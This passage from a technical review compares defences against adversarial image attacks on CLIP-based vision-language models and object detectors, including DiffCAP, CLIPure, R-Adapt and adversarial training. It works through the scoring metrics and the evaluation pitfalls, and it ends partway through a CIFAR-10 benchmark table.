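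They tested all four models with 20-step PGD at 1/255. Each cell below gives clean accuracy, robust accuracy and, in brackets, the share kept.

| Method | Caltech101 | ImageNet | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-Sketch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TeCoA | 85.3 → 71.8 (0.84) | 63.5 → 41.3 (0.65) | 55.6 → 37.3 (0.67) | 34.4 → 22.9 (0.67) |
| PMG-AFT | 90.3 → 77.8 (0.86) | 53.6 → 35.1 (0.65) | 59.3 → 41.1 (0.69) | 35.4 → 24.1 (0.68) |
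| TGA-ZSR | 81.7 → 71.7 (0.88) | 71.0 → 52.8 (0.74) | 57.6 → 40.7 (0.71) | 38.5 → 27.5 (0.71) |
| AGFT | 91.1 → 82.2 (0.90) | 60.1 → 45.0 (0.75) | 61.7 → 45.2 (0.73) | 39.6 → 29.6 (0.75) |

The share of clean accuracy kept under attack hardly changes between ImageNet, ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch, a set of black-and-white drawings. For TGA-ZSR, clean accuracy falls from 71.0% on ImageNet to 38.5% on the sketches, while the share kept falls only from 0.74 to 0.71. Robust accuracy drops by 25 points, almost entirely because the model recognises fewer sketches than ImageNet images even without an attack. Comparing only robust accuracy would make the defence appear to have largely failed on drawings.

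The contrast with the CIFAR-10 models may come from CLIP's training before fine-tuning, which already covered many renditions. The attacks were also much weaker here, at 1/255 instead of 8/255, and the CIFAR-10 averages include corruptions such as fog. The two studies don't show which of these differences matters.

Fine-tuning on photographs does seem to lower accuracy on other datasets. TGA-ZSR raised clean accuracy on ImageNet by 11 points over the original CLIP's 59.5%, but its average over 15 datasets fell by 11 points, to 55.1%. In robust accuracy, it leads by a wide margin on ImageNet but comes third on ImageNet-R, behind AGFT and PMG-AFT. Three of the six pairs of methods change order between the two datasets. The cause is again mostly c, because TGA-ZSR still keeps a larger share of its correct answers under attack than PMG-AFT does.

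ImageNet-R and ImageNet are not exactly matched, because choosing among ImageNet-R's 200 classes is easier than choosing among ImageNet's 1,000. This helps explain why two of the models have higher clean accuracy on the renditions than on the photographs.

### How DiffCAP works

Fu and colleagues propose DiffCAP, a purifier that chooses how much noise to add to each image, whereas DiffPure adds the same amount to every image. Too little noise leaves some of the attack in place, while too much destroys detail that the classifier needs.

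DiffCAP adds noise in small steps. After a total time t, the image is

x(t) = √α(t) · x′ + √(1 − α(t)) · z,

where x′ is the attacked image, z is random noise, and α(t) = exp(−0.1t − 9.95t²) with the settings in the paper. After each step of 0.01, DiffCAP computes a CLIP embedding of the noisy image and compares it with the embedding from the step before. When their cosine similarity reaches 0.96, it stops adding noise and a diffusion model cleans the result. At DiffPure's usual time of 0.075, the noise has a weight of about 0.25. DiffCAP typically needs about a third of that time, when the weight is about 0.09.

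The 0.96 threshold comes from 100 pairs of clean and attacked images. The researchers add noise to both images in each pair and record how much the embeddings move at each step. At first, the attacked images' embeddings move differently from the clean ones'. Once a statistical comparison can no longer separate the two groups, they use the clean images' average similarity as the threshold.

Fu and colleagues justify the approach with a known result about classifying noisy images. Suppose that, with noise of standard deviation σ, the model gives a clean image's correct label with probability at least p₁ and any other label with probability at most p₂. The correct label then remains the most likely answer after any change δ with

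‖δ‖₂ < (σ / 2) · [Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂)],

where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. If p₁ is 0.9 and p₂ is 0.05, the limit is about 1.46σ. If they are 0.6 and 0.3, it is only 0.39σ, and covering the same attack takes nearly four times as much noise. An unfamiliar image with a small margin may therefore need noise that would also erase the object.

However, the guarantee doesn't cover the experiments. An attack at 4/255 on a 224 by 224 pixel image can have an ℓ2 size of about 6.1. For the guarantee to hold against such an attack, σ would have to be about 4.2 on colour values that run from 0 to 1, even with the more favourable probabilities. DiffCAP usually stops when σ is about 0.09. Its success at such low noise probably depends on these particular attacks being fragile.

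### DiffCAP on Caltech101 and ImageNet-R

The classification tests used 1,000 images from each dataset and two gradient attacks from AutoAttack, with 100 steps each. The attacker knew CLIP but not the purifier around it. Every attack reduced undefended CLIP to 0%, so normalised recovery is simply defended accuracy divided by the undefended clean accuracy of 83.3% or 87.9%. These are the results at 4/255:

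| Defence | Caltech101: clean | Attacked | Recovery | ImageNet-R: clean | Attacked | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TeCoA, trained at 4/255 | 78.4% | 60.9% | 0.73 | 74.3% | 41.9% | 0.48 |
| FARE, trained at 4/255 | 84.7% | 64.1% | 0.77 | 80.2% | 40.6% | 0.46 |
| JPEG-DL (trainable compression) | 83.9% | 33.4% | 0.40 | 87.8% | 16.4% | 0.19 |
| DiffPure | 83.6% | 83.1% | 1.00 | 81.0% | 79.7% | 0.91 |
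| CLIPure | 82.9% | 80.1% | 0.96 | 87.7% | 84.6% | 0.96 |
| DiffCAP | 82.6% | 80.9% | 0.97 | 87.2% | 81.1% | 0.92 |

Five of the six defences recover a smaller share on ImageNet-R than on Caltech101, and CLIPure recovers the same share on both. Undefended CLIP has higher clean accuracy on ImageNet-R, so lower clean accuracy cannot explain the difference in r.

Caltech101 is unusually easy to defend, so the lower recovery on ImageNet-R should not be blamed on the renditions. In Cui and colleagues' results, the fine-tuned models kept 84% to 90% of their correct answers on Caltech101, but only 65% to 75% on ordinary ImageNet photographs and 67% to 73% on ImageNet-R. Caltech101's classes are mostly very different from one another, while ImageNet and ImageNet-R both include similar breeds of dog. A fairer test would compare the same model, with the same 200 labels, on attacked ImageNet-200 photographs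 and ImageNet-R renditions.

Fu and colleagues also repeated the test with five different CLIP encoders in DiffCAP. The default, ViT-B/32, has the largest loss on ImageNet-R.

| Encoder | Caltech101: clean → 4/255 | Loss | ImageNet-R: clean → 4/255 | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RN50 | 82.8 → 82.5 | 0.3 | 84.2 → 80.8 | 3.4 |
| RN101 | 83.2 → 81.2 | 2.0 | 86.7 → 84.1 | 2.6 |
| ViT-B/32 | 82.6 → 80.9 | 1.7 | 87.2 → 81.1 | 6.1 |
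| ViT-B/16 | 83.0 → 80.9 | 2.1 | 84.7 → 82.2 | 2.5 |
| ViT-L/14 | 82.1 → 81.5 | 0.6 | 85.5 → 81.4 | 4.1 |

All five encoders lose more accuracy on ImageNet-R, but the difference between the two losses is only 0.6 points for RN101 and 0.4 for ViT-B/16. If each accuracy came from a separate sample of 1,000 images, the margin of error on such a difference would be about ±4.7 points. Testing the same images before and after the attack narrows the margin, to about ±2.5 points if about 80 answers in each dataset changed between right and wrong. The 4.4-point difference for ViT-B/32 would then be well outside the margin, and the differences for RN50 and ViT-L/14 would be just outside it. The five results are also not independent if the encoders were tested on the same images.

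### Which CLIP did the classifying?

The clean accuracies look too high for ViT-B/32, the paper's default encoder. In a separate test on ImageNet photographs, Fu and colleagues report 75.5% for undefended CLIP, which is close to the 76.2% of OpenAI's best original model, whereas Cui and colleagues measured 59.5% for ViT-B/32. The TeCoA scores also differ. The model trained at 2/255 in the DiffCAP comparison scores 80.1% on clean ImageNet-R images, while Cui and colleagues' version, trained more gently at 1/255, scores 55.6%.

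A likely explanation is that a larger CLIP classified the images and ViT-B/32 only decided when DiffCAP should stop adding noise. This would also explain why changing the encoder made so little difference. RN50 is a much weaker classifier than ViT-L/14, yet clean accuracy on ImageNet-R was 84.2% with RN50 and 85.5% with ViT-L/14. If this explanation is right, the five rows compare stopping rules for a single classifier and don't show how recovery varies with the strength of CLIP.

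The difference is reversed on Caltech101, where c is 83.3% in the DiffCAP paper and 92.0% for Cui and colleagues' ViT-B/32, so the two papers probably also used different prompts, labels or test images. Because c differs this much, their robust accuracies are not comparable even when the encoder has the same name.

### Do purifiers distort drawings?

DiffPure lowers clean accuracy on ImageNet-R by 6.9 points but leaves accuracy on Caltech101 almost unchanged. The drop seems to occur because its diffusion model learned from photographs. The attack lowers accuracy by only another 1.3 points, so most of the accuracy that DiffPure fails to recover on ImageNet-R is lost through DiffPure itself. DiffCAP uses less noise and lowers clean accuracy by only 0.7 points, but the attack then lowers accuracy by another 6.1 points.

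A test on sketches counts against the idea that drawings are the problem. Fu and colleagues attacked CLIP at 4/255 on ImageNet photographs and on ImageNet-Sketch. They made the task harder by reducing the resolution and using uneven numbers of images per class. Figures in brackets are attacked accuracy as a share of undefended clean accuracy.

| Setting | ImageNet photographs | ImageNet-Sketch |
|---|---|---|
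| Undefended, clean | 75.5% | 58.5% |
| DiffPure, attacked | 63.5% (0.84) | 50.1% (0.86) |
| DiffCAP, threshold 0.95 | 69.2% (0.92) | 51.9% (0.89) |
| DiffCAP, threshold 0.96 | 67.6% (0.90) | 52.5% (0.90) |
| DiffCAP, threshold 0.97 | 66.7% (0.88) | 53.1% (0.91) |

DiffPure and DiffCAP (at its default threshold) each recover about the same share on sketches as on photographs. Their accuracy is about 15 points lower on sketches because c is lower. The loss of fine detail may therefore hurt whenever classes are hard to tell apart, in photographs or drawings. Paintings, toys and embroidery could still behave differently from black-and-white outlines.

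### Thresholds set on other images

The calibration procedure chose a threshold of 0.95 for the photographs and 0.97 for the sketches. The same table shows that using the sketch threshold on photographs lowers accuracy by 2.5 points, and using the photograph threshold on sketches lowers it by 1.2. Both drops are small compared with the 17-point difference in clean accuracy. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, the default threshold gave 79.6% and a recalibrated one 80.9%. Undefended CLIP scored only 75.2% on the clean digits, so here too the defence must have corrected some of the model's original mistakes.

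The main DiffCAP results on ImageNet-R don't test whether a threshold carries over to other datasets, because the calibration pairs came from the datasets used in the experiments. CSR is a broader test because it uses one detection threshold, 0.85, for all 16 of its datasets. Clean accuracy fell by 0.7 points on average and by 2.9 at most, so false alarms did little harm on any dataset.

Line drawings could be a harder case for CSR. It flags an image as suspicious if blurring changes its embedding a lot, and a drawing may be mostly thin, sharp lines. A clean sketch could then trigger the correction, which would push its embedding away from a position where CLIP classified it correctly. Nobody has yet reported testing this on ImageNet-R.

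## How are defences scored on COCO?

A COCO image has no single correct label, because it usually shows several objects and a model can describe it well in many ways. The correct answer depends on the task, and each task has its own score: CIDEr for captioning, recall at 1 for matching images with text, accuracy for question answering, and mean average precision for object detection. A defence can restore one of these scores almost completely and barely change another.

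### Captions

CIDEr (Consensus-based Image Description Evaluation) compares the words and short phrases in a model's caption with those in the human captions. Each phrase gets a weight equal to its frequency in the caption times log(N/d), where N is the number of test images and d is the number whose human captions contain the phrase. Rare phrases therefore count for more. If gₙ(c) is the list of weights for all phrases of n words in caption c, and s₁ to sₘ are the human captions, then

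CIDEr(c) = ¼ · Σₙ (1/m) · Σⱼ cos(gₙ(c), gₙ(sⱼ)), with n from 1 to 4.

Suppose a person wrote "a dog catches a frisbee" and the model wrote "a dog with a frisbee". In a test set of 1,000 images, "frisbee" might appear in the captions of 10 images, "catches" in 20, "dog" in 50, "with" in 500 and "a" in all 1,000. The weights of these words are proportional to 4.6, 3.9, 3.0, 0.7 and 0, and the cosine similarity for single words is 0.81. Two of the four two-word phrases match, which gives 0.5 if all the phrases have equal weight. No three- or four-word phrases match, so the score is (0.81 + 0.5 + 0 + 0)/4, or about 0.33.

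The usual version of CIDEr also penalises repetition and differences in length. Papers scale it so that a perfect match would score 1,000, and the example would score about 330. People describing the same picture seldom choose the same phrases, so averages over a whole test set are often near 100. CIDEr is not a percentage, and scores above 100 are common.

An attack on a caption model alters the image so that the model assigns lower probability to the human captions. In one example from Fu and colleagues, the attacked model described a teddy bear as a woman. DiffCAP purifies the image by adding noise until the image's embedding settles, then removing the noise. After this, the model again described a brown teddy bear with a red bow.

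### DiffCAP on 500 COCO images

Fu and colleagues tested DiffCAP on 500 random COCO images with two models, OpenFlamingo and LLaVA-1.5, that connect a CLIP image encoder to a language model. They first ran 100 steps of AutoAttack's version of PGD at low numerical precision, then ran a more precise attack on the images whose captions were still too good. The attacker knew the caption model but not the defence. These are the CIDEr scores, with attacks at 4/255:

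| Defence | OpenFlamingo: clean | Attacked | LLaVA: clean | Attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.7 | 1.1 | 115.5 | 3.1 |
| TeCoA, trained at 4/255 | 66.9 | 21.6 | 88.3 | 35.3 |
| FARE, trained at 4/255 | 74.1 | 22.8 | 102.4 | 40.9 |
| JPEG-DL | 78.2 | 43.9 | 113.3 | 77.2 |
| DiffPure | 74.9 | 72.3 | 106.5 | 105.0 |
| CLIPure | 80.8 | 5.3 | 115.1 | 3.4 |
| DiffCAP | 81.4 | 78.4 | 120.4 | 116.9 |

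With OpenFlamingo, DiffCAP's normalised recovery (the share of the lost score that it restores) is (78.4 − 1.1) / (79.7 − 1.1), or 0.98. JPEG-DL's is 42.8/78.6, or 0.54. JPEG-DL's result depends heavily on the budget, and at 16/255 its score falls to 5.2, while DiffCAP still reaches 74.8.

DiffCAP's lead over DiffPure comes partly from DiffPure's diffusion time, which sets the fixed amount of noise it adds to every image. With LLaVA at 4/255, DiffCAP led by 11.9 points when DiffPure used its standard time of 0.075, and by 5.9 points when Fu and colleagues shortened it to 0.02. The standard time seems to remove detail that a caption model needs. With the shorter time, though, DiffCAP's lead grew to 18.2 points under a stronger attack at 8/255.

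LLaVA with DiffCAP scores 116.9 on attacked images, slightly more than the undefended model's 115.5 on clean ones, so normalised recovery is 1.01. The attack still lowers the defended model's score, which is 120.4 on clean images. Purification raised the clean score by 4.9 points, possibly because it led LLaVA to write plainer captions that match more of the human wording. This raises the CIDEr score even if the captions are no more accurate.

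The gain may also depend on which images were sampled. In a separate test on 100 COCO images, DiffCAP lowered LLaVA's clean score from 125.9 to 122.2, although it may have added more noise there. On Flickr30k, another set of captioned photographs, it lowered the clean score from 77.5 to 75.0. There is little reason to think DiffCAP generally improves captions.

### Why CLIPure fails at captions

CLIPure was the best defence at 4/255 in Fu and colleagues' classification test on ImageNet-R, where it scored 84.6%. On attacked COCO images it was the worst, with a CIDEr score of 5.3 for OpenFlamingo and 3.4 for LLaVA. Classification and captioning use different parts of CLIP's output, which probably matters more than the difference in images.

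CLIP's image encoder divides an image into patches and produces a list of numbers, called a token, for each patch, plus one summary token for the whole image. Zero-shot classification uses only the summary token, which is the one CLIPure cleans. Caption models rely mainly on the patch tokens. Fu and colleagues suggest that CLIPure fails because it doesn't remove the attack from those tokens.

The other LLaVA results fit this explanation. If the language model hardly uses the summary token, cleaning the token should have little effect on the model's answers for any image, and CLIPure changes LLaVA's score by less than half a point on both clean and attacked images. The OpenFlamingo results fit less well, because CLIPure raised that model's accuracy on attacked questions from 0% to 17.5%, so its correction must have affected some answers.

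DiffPure and DiffCAP avoid the problem because they clean the pixels before the encoder produces any tokens. A defence that corrects only CLIP's final embedding needs a separate test on captions, even if it does well at classification.

### Matching images with text

In image-text retrieval, a model compares an image with many captions and ranks them by similarity. Recall at 1 is the share of images for which a correct caption comes first. Researchers can also reverse the task and search for the image that matches a caption. Here are invented cosine similarities for three images and three captions:

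| Image | "A dog with a frisbee" | "A plate of pasta" | "Two people on skis" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0.31 | 0.18 | 0.20 |
| Pasta | 0.17 | 0.29 | 0.16 |
| Skiers | 0.24 | 0.15 | 0.22 |

The model matches the dog and the pasta correctly but gives the image of the skiers the dog's caption, so recall at 1 is 2/3. An attacker tries to push an image's embedding away from that of its caption. If an attack cuts the dog image's similarity to its caption from 0.31 to 0.19, the skiing caption ranks first and recall falls to 1/3. Recall also tends to fall as the number of candidate captions grows, so a result on 1,000 captions is not comparable with one on 5,000.

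Patel, Allie and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Vision-Language Models via Tensor Decomposition*, used this score to test a defence that simplifies CLIP's internal values. At chosen layers, the defence takes the array of values T and builds an approximation T̂ from far fewer numbers. The aim is to keep the main structure of the image and drop the fine variations that carry the attack. The next layer then receives

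αT + (1 − α)T̂.

With α = 0.1, the result is nine tenths approximation and one tenth original. The rank of the approximation controls how much detail it keeps. In tests on a single layer, ranks from 8 to 32 worked best, while ranks of 256 and above kept too much of the attack.

The main evaluation used 3,000 image-text pairs, the small CLIP model ViT-B/32 and ten-step PGD at 8/255. On COCO, recall at 1 under attack was 3.8% without the defence and 11.9% with the best version, which was applied to five layers.

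Patel and colleagues describe this in their abstract as recovering "8.1% performance". A later section of the paper shows that they mean 8.1 percentage points, the difference between 11.9% and 3.8%. The share of the loss that the defence recovered depends on clean recall, which the paper's text doesn't give. If clean recall were 50%, normalised recovery would be 8.1/46.2, or about 0.18. The defended model still failed on 88% of the attacked examples.

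The defence's speed also depends on how many layers it is applied to. Patel and colleagues conclude that it adds only 22% to the running time, but that figure is for one layer. Applying it to five layers, as in the best COCO result, made the model take almost four times as long.

### Questions about images

VQAv2 is a collection of questions about COCO images, with ten human answers to each. The usual score for a model's answer is

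accuracy = min(number of people who gave that answer / 3, 1).

Suppose eight people answer "bear" and two answer "teddy bear". A model that answers "bear" scores 1, and one that answers "teddy bear" scores 2/3. The official calculation averages over every group of nine people, which lowers the second score to 0.6. An attack tries to make the accepted answers unlikely. It can succeed even if the model reads most of the scene correctly, because a question may concern only one small object.

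Fu and colleagues also tested 500 VQAv2 questions. Attacks at 4/255 cut LLaVA's accuracy from 74.5% to 0%, and DiffCAP restored it to 68.5%, a normalised recovery of 0.92. DiffCAP lowered accuracy on clean images to 70.3%, so the purifier itself accounts for 4.2 of the 6 points still missing. On clean COCO images, however, it had raised LLaVA's caption score. Answering questions may depend more than captioning on small details that purification removes.

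*CODEFEND* (Zhu, Hua and colleagues, 2025) instead scored captions with a CLIP score, which measures similarity in meaning and so doesn't require the same wording. However, a completely wrong caption can keep most of its CLIP score. BLIP-2, a caption model, still scored 61 under a targeted attack that succeeded on every image, whereas attacks in Fu and colleagues' tests brought CIDEr close to zero.

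In two of Zhu and colleagues' tests on attacked COCO images, DiffPure did worse than no defence. These are the results for the model BLIP when CoDefend's purifier had trained on a different attack:

| Attack | Measure | No defence | DiffPure | CoDefend's purifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VLAttack | CLIP score for captions | 77.1 | 74.2 | 76.6 |
| VLAttack | Question accuracy | 50.4% | 44.5% | 58.8% |
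| BSA | CLIP score for captions | 77.3 | 74.1 | 77.6 |
| BSA | Question accuracy | 61.8% | 50.4% | 64.1% |

DiffPure lowered BLIP's CLIP score on clean images from 92.8 to 83.8, so the harm from purification probably outweighed the benefit of weakening the attack. The question accuracies are consistent with test sets of only 119 and 131 questions, which would give each accuracy a margin of error of about nine percentage points. CoDefend's purifier improves question accuracy over no defence under both attacks but hardly changes the caption scores.

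### Finding objects

An object detector has to draw a box around each object and name the object. To decide whether a box is close enough, evaluators divide the area where the predicted and correct boxes overlap by the total area the two cover. This ratio is called intersection over union, or IoU. If both boxes are 100 by 100 pixels and the predicted one is 20 pixels too far to the right, the overlap is 8,000 pixels, the total is 12,000 and the IoU is 0.67.

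Average precision (AP) also accounts for false and missed detections. The evaluator ranks all boxes for a category by the detector's confidence and goes down the list. At each point, precision is the share of boxes so far that are correct, and recall is the share of real objects found. AP is the average precision over all levels of recall, and mean average precision (mAP) is the average AP over all categories.

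Suppose an image contains two dogs and the detector's three most confident "dog" boxes are correct, false and correct, in that order. Precision is 1 when the detector finds the first dog and 2/3 when it finds the second, so AP is about 0.83. If an attack hides the second dog, AP falls to 0.5. If the attack instead adds a false box with higher confidence than the other three, precision is 1/2 at both dogs and AP also falls to 0.5. A false box ranked below both correct ones would not change AP.

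COCO's main score averages mAP over ten IoU thresholds, from 0.50 to 0.95 in steps of 0.05. A predicted box with an IoU of 0.67 passes the first four thresholds and fails the other six. If it were the only prediction for the only object, the score at the 0.50 threshold (AP50) would be 1, but the main score would be 0.4. If a paper reports "mAP" without the thresholds, the number could be either score.

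Attacks can make a detector miss objects, mislabel them or detect ones that aren't there, as Lébé, Prudent and colleagues explain in *LipSSD* (2026). They can also shift the bounding boxes. Winter, Martini and colleagues argue in *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness and Adversarial Training Strategies for Object Detection* (2026) that mAP measures overall damage well but doesn't isolate these effects. Many papers therefore report an attack success rate, but they define success differently. One requires the wrong label on a box with an IoU above 0.3, while another counts a detection as correct if its IoU is above 0.5 and its confidence passes a threshold that varies by detector. The perturbation budget can also be ambiguous, because some attacks apply ε to each step rather than to the total change.

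The choice of score also matters for adversarial patches, which are visible patterns confined to part of an image. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (Zheng, Sun and colleagues, 2025) found that the AP of the attacked object was a better guide to how well a defence worked than the defence's accuracy in locating the patch.

### Detectors under attack

Li, Chen and Hu (2023), in *On the Importance of Backbone to the Adversarial Robustness of Object Detectors*, tested adversarial training as a defence for three kinds of detector on 5,000 COCO images. The attacker had full access to the trained detector and used 20-step PGD at 4/255, aimed at the labels, the boxes or both.

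The study asked whether the backbone, the part of a detector that extracts visual features, should already be robust before the detector trains on COCO. Earlier defences had started from an ordinary ImageNet backbone. Li, Chen and Hu started from one adversarially trained on ImageNet and then trained the whole detector on attacked COCO images. These are the AP50 scores for a detector called Faster R-CNN:

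| Training | Clean | Labels attacked | Boxes attacked | Both attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 62.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| Adversarial, ordinary backbone | 41.2 | 18.6 | 33.7 | 22.1 |
| Adversarial, robust backbone | 49.3 | 25.5 | 40.5 | 29.3 |
| Adversarial, newer robust backbone | 55.4 | 32.4 | 46.4 | 35.9 |

A robust backbone raised the score on both clean and attacked images, and a newer design raised it further. The detector in the third row kept 82% of its clean score under attacks on the boxes but only 52% under attacks on the labels. Attacking both did less damage than attacking the labels alone, perhaps because the attacker had to split the same budget between two aims. Testing only box attacks would make this detector look much more robust than it is.

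The attacks mainly made the detectors miss objects or mistake background for objects. Scores fell proportionally most for small objects. Under the label attack, the third detector's main COCO score fell from 15.0 to 5.6 for small objects, keeping 37% of its clean value, and from 40.7 to 22.2 for large ones, keeping 55%. The other two kinds of detector showed the same pattern. Li, Chen and Hu conclude that robustness at each size depends on clean accuracy at that size, but this doesn't fully explain the larger proportional drop for small objects.

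Weak attacks have misled researchers in object detection as well as in classification. On another dataset, Pascal VOC, the AARD defence had a published AP50 of 41.5 under a label attack at 8/255. When Li, Chen and Hu reduced only the attack's step size, the score fell to 0.7, below the undefended detector's 1.3.

Newer detectors that use transformers, the type of network behind most language models, can look robust when the attacker develops the attack on a substitute model. Winter and colleagues found that recent attacks transferred poorly to these detectors. But *Corrupting Attention* (2026) describes a direct attack that cut the main COCO score of DETR, a transformer detector, from 42.1 to 0.97.

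*Autoencoder-based Denoising Defense against Adversarial Attacks on Object Detection* (Song, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested a purifier on 999 COCO images of vehicles. A small network compressed and rebuilt each image before the YOLOv5 detector processed it. The attack added a smooth artificial texture called Perlin noise and didn't use the detector's gradients, so it was probably far from the worst case. The last two columns are calculated from the published scores.

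| Score | Clean | Attacked | Defended | Change from attacked score | Normalised recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| mAP, ten thresholds | 0.289 | 0.164 | 0.170 | +3.7% | 0.05 |
| mAP at IoU 0.50 | 0.486 | 0.278 | 0.308 | +10.8% | 0.14 |
| mAP at IoU 0.75 | 0.300 | 0.168 | 0.160 | −4.8% | −0.06 |

The purifier helped YOLOv5 locate objects approximately but made its boxes less precise. Song and colleagues attribute the loss of precision to detail lost when the network rebuilds the image. So whether the defence seems to work depends on how precise a box has to be.

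Song and colleagues report a 3.7% "recovery" in mAP, which they calculate as a percentage of the attacked score. By that method, Patel and colleagues' improvement from 3.8% to 11.9%, a gain of 8.1 percentage points, would be a recovery of 213%.

### Why not average these scores with classification accuracy?

An average of classification accuracy and CIDEr depends on an arbitrary choice of scale, because a point of accuracy is one image in a hundred but a point of CIDEr doesn't correspond to any number of images. Suppose defence X has 80% accuracy and a CIDEr score of 70, while defence Y has 70% and 85. Y has the higher average, 77.5 to 75. Some software reports the same CIDEr scores as 0.70 and 0.85, which gives X the higher average, 40.4 to 35.4.

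Normalised recovery removes the units, but averaging it across tasks can still hide a failure on one of them. CLIPure's recovery at 4/255 is 0.96 for classification on ImageNet-R and 0.05 for OpenFlamingo's captions on COCO. The average, about 0.5, wrongly suggests that CLIPure works moderately well on both tasks.

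## Why report clean accuracy, accuracy per attack and averages?

A results table for a defence usually has a column for clean images, a column for each attack and an average. Clean accuracy shows how much accuracy the defence loses on images that haven't been attacked. Accuracy per attack can expose faults in the defence or in the test. An average makes a long table easier to compare, but it can make a weak defence look strong, because an attacker can choose whichever attack works best. The per-example worst case accounts for this by counting an image as correct only if the model withstands every attack on it.

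### What a defence costs when nobody attacks

If attacks are rare and mistakes on attacked images do little harm, any loss of clean accuracy may be too high a price, as Carlini and colleagues point out. Suppose that a share q of the images a model receives are attacked. Its expected accuracy is then

(1 − q) × clean accuracy + q × robust accuracy,

with the defence in place for both. Take two invented defences. X has 90% clean and 40% robust accuracy, and Y has 80% and 60%. If 1% of images are attacked, X scores 89.5% and Y 79.8%. If half are, X scores 65% and Y 70%. They tie when

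90 − 50q = 80 − 20q,

which gives q = 1/3. In general, the tie comes at

q = Δc / (Δc + Δr),

where Δc is X's lead in clean accuracy and Δr is Y's lead in robust accuracy. A plain average of clean and robust accuracy is the same as setting q to one half, which is far more attacks than most systems are likely to meet.

Errors on attacked images may also do more harm than ordinary errors. If each does 20 times as much harm, Δr in the formula becomes 20 × 20 = 400, and the share of attacked images at which the tie occurs falls to 10/410, or about 2.4%.

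Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes VLMs Robust?*, looked for the source of this drawback in adversarially trained CLIP models. They replaced the layers of ordinary CLIP one after another with those of FARE, an adversarially trained version. On Caltech256 at 4/255, replacing only the first layer raised robust accuracy from 0% to 55.0%, and adding the first attention module raised it to 80.7%. Replacing the deeper layers added little, and on Flowers102, a set of flower photographs, it lowered both clean and robust accuracy.

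The R-Adapt defence therefore does not change CLIP's weights and modifies only the start of the network. It blurs the image slightly and replaces the output of the first attention module with a fixed array of numbers, the same for every image. The image's content still reaches later layers through a connection that bypasses the module. The simplest version gets the array by feeding CLIP a plain white image. R-Adapt+ tunes the array on 2,000 attacked ImageNet images and mixes in some of the module's normal output.

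The table gives averages over 16 datasets. The last column, calculated with the tie formula, gives the share of images that must be attacked for each defence to match the overall accuracy of undefended CLIP.

| Method | Clean | Robust, 4/255 | Break-even share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended CLIP | 69.8% | 0.0% | |
| TeCoA | 49.6% | 48.2% | 30% |
| TGA-ZSR | 56.3% | 50.2% | 21% |
| FARE | 56.2% | 52.8% | 20% |
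| R-Adapt, white image | 66.2% | 48.4% | 7% |
| R-Adapt, array from FARE | 64.5% | 55.6% | 9% |
| R-Adapt+ | 67.0% | 57.2% | 5% |

TeCoA and the simplest version of R-Adapt have equal robust accuracy. When clean accuracy is also counted, TeCoA is worth using only if nearly a third of images are attacked, while R-Adapt is worth using if about one in fourteen are.

The robust accuracies are less certain than the clean ones. Nie and colleagues label them "AutoAttack", but the averages match their results for only the first of AutoAttack's four attacks. Under ordinary PGD at the same budget, the simplest R-Adapt scores 39.2% and TeCoA 48.4%, so whether they are equal depends on the attack. TeCoA also loses surprisingly little accuracy from clean to attacked images, about one point. In Fu and colleagues' tests of DiffCAP, a TeCoA model trained at the same budget lost 17.5 points on Caltech101.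 Nie and colleagues may have made their attacked images using plain CLIP instead of each defended model, which could explain the small loss. R-Adapt's lead in clean accuracy doesn't depend on how the attacked images were made.

### Clean accuracy as a check on the test

Many test-time defences have a setting that trades clean accuracy for robust accuracy. ReACT-CLIP, for example, corrects an image only if its suspicion score passes a threshold. When Malik and colleagues raised the threshold from 0.6 to 0.9, average clean accuracy over 12 datasets rose from 64.5% to 66.2%, while robust accuracy at 1/255 fell from 59.6% to 55.3%. By the tie formula, the higher threshold gives higher overall accuracy if fewer than about 27% of images are attacked. For attacks at 4/255, which are easier to detect, the limit is about 69%. Reporting only robust accuracy would encourage researchers to choose a low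 threshold.

AOM, a related defence, has no threshold and corrects every image. Its average clean accuracy is 50.6%, compared with 66.5% for undefended CLIP. Defend-CLIP applies the same correction only to suspicious images, and its average clean accuracy is 62.7%.

Clean accuracy can also reveal a faulty test. When Malik and colleagues attacked every test image and tried strong settings of the correction used by AOM and Defend-CLIP, they measured robust accuracies of up to 85.3%, almost 19 points above undefended CLIP's clean accuracy. The 85.3% figure came from the largest attack budget they tried in that test, 16/255.

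The cause is what they call label leakage, which may also explain why CSR did better on some attacked datasets than CLIP did on clean ones. An attack pushes an image away from its correct label, so a defence that reverses the push can correct images the model had misclassified before the attack. To test this, Malik and colleagues applied the correction to the same misclassified images without attacking them first. Almost none were then classified correctly, whereas tens of thousands were after an attack. At Defend-CLIP's published settings the effect was smaller, adding 0.5 to 4.5 points depending on the budget.

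Their remedy is to attack only the images that undefended CLIP classifies correctly and pass the rest through the defence unchanged. This keeps the whole test set in the score and matches what a sensible attacker would do, since there is no reason to attack an image the model already gets wrong.

Some defences reject images that look suspicious, so a single clean accuracy isn't enough to evaluate them. A defence could correctly classify nearly every image it accepts while rejecting half of all clean images. Carlini and colleagues recommend a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, which shows the fraction of clean images wrongly rejected and the fraction of attacked images caught at each threshold.

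### What accuracy per attack can reveal

Dong, Fu and colleagues, in *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness on Image Classification*, tested eight CIFAR-10 models in 2020 against 11 attacks at 8/255. The models are old, but the results show well what a column for each attack is good for. Here are six of the models and four of the attacks:

| Model | Clean | FGSM | BIM | BIM, transferred | NATTACK |
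|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 92.6% | 21.6% | 0.0% | 70.3% | 0.0% |
| PGD training | 87.3% | 56.0% | 48.3% | 70.2% | 48.6% |
| TRADES | 84.9% | 60.9% | 56.8% | 72.2% | 55.8% |
| Convex | 66.3% | 36.6% | 34.3% | 56.7% | 33.1% |
| RSE | 86.1% | 29.0% | 23.5% | 60.0% | 48.6% |
| ADP | 94.1% | 56.0% | 12.2% | 71.4% | 2.4% |

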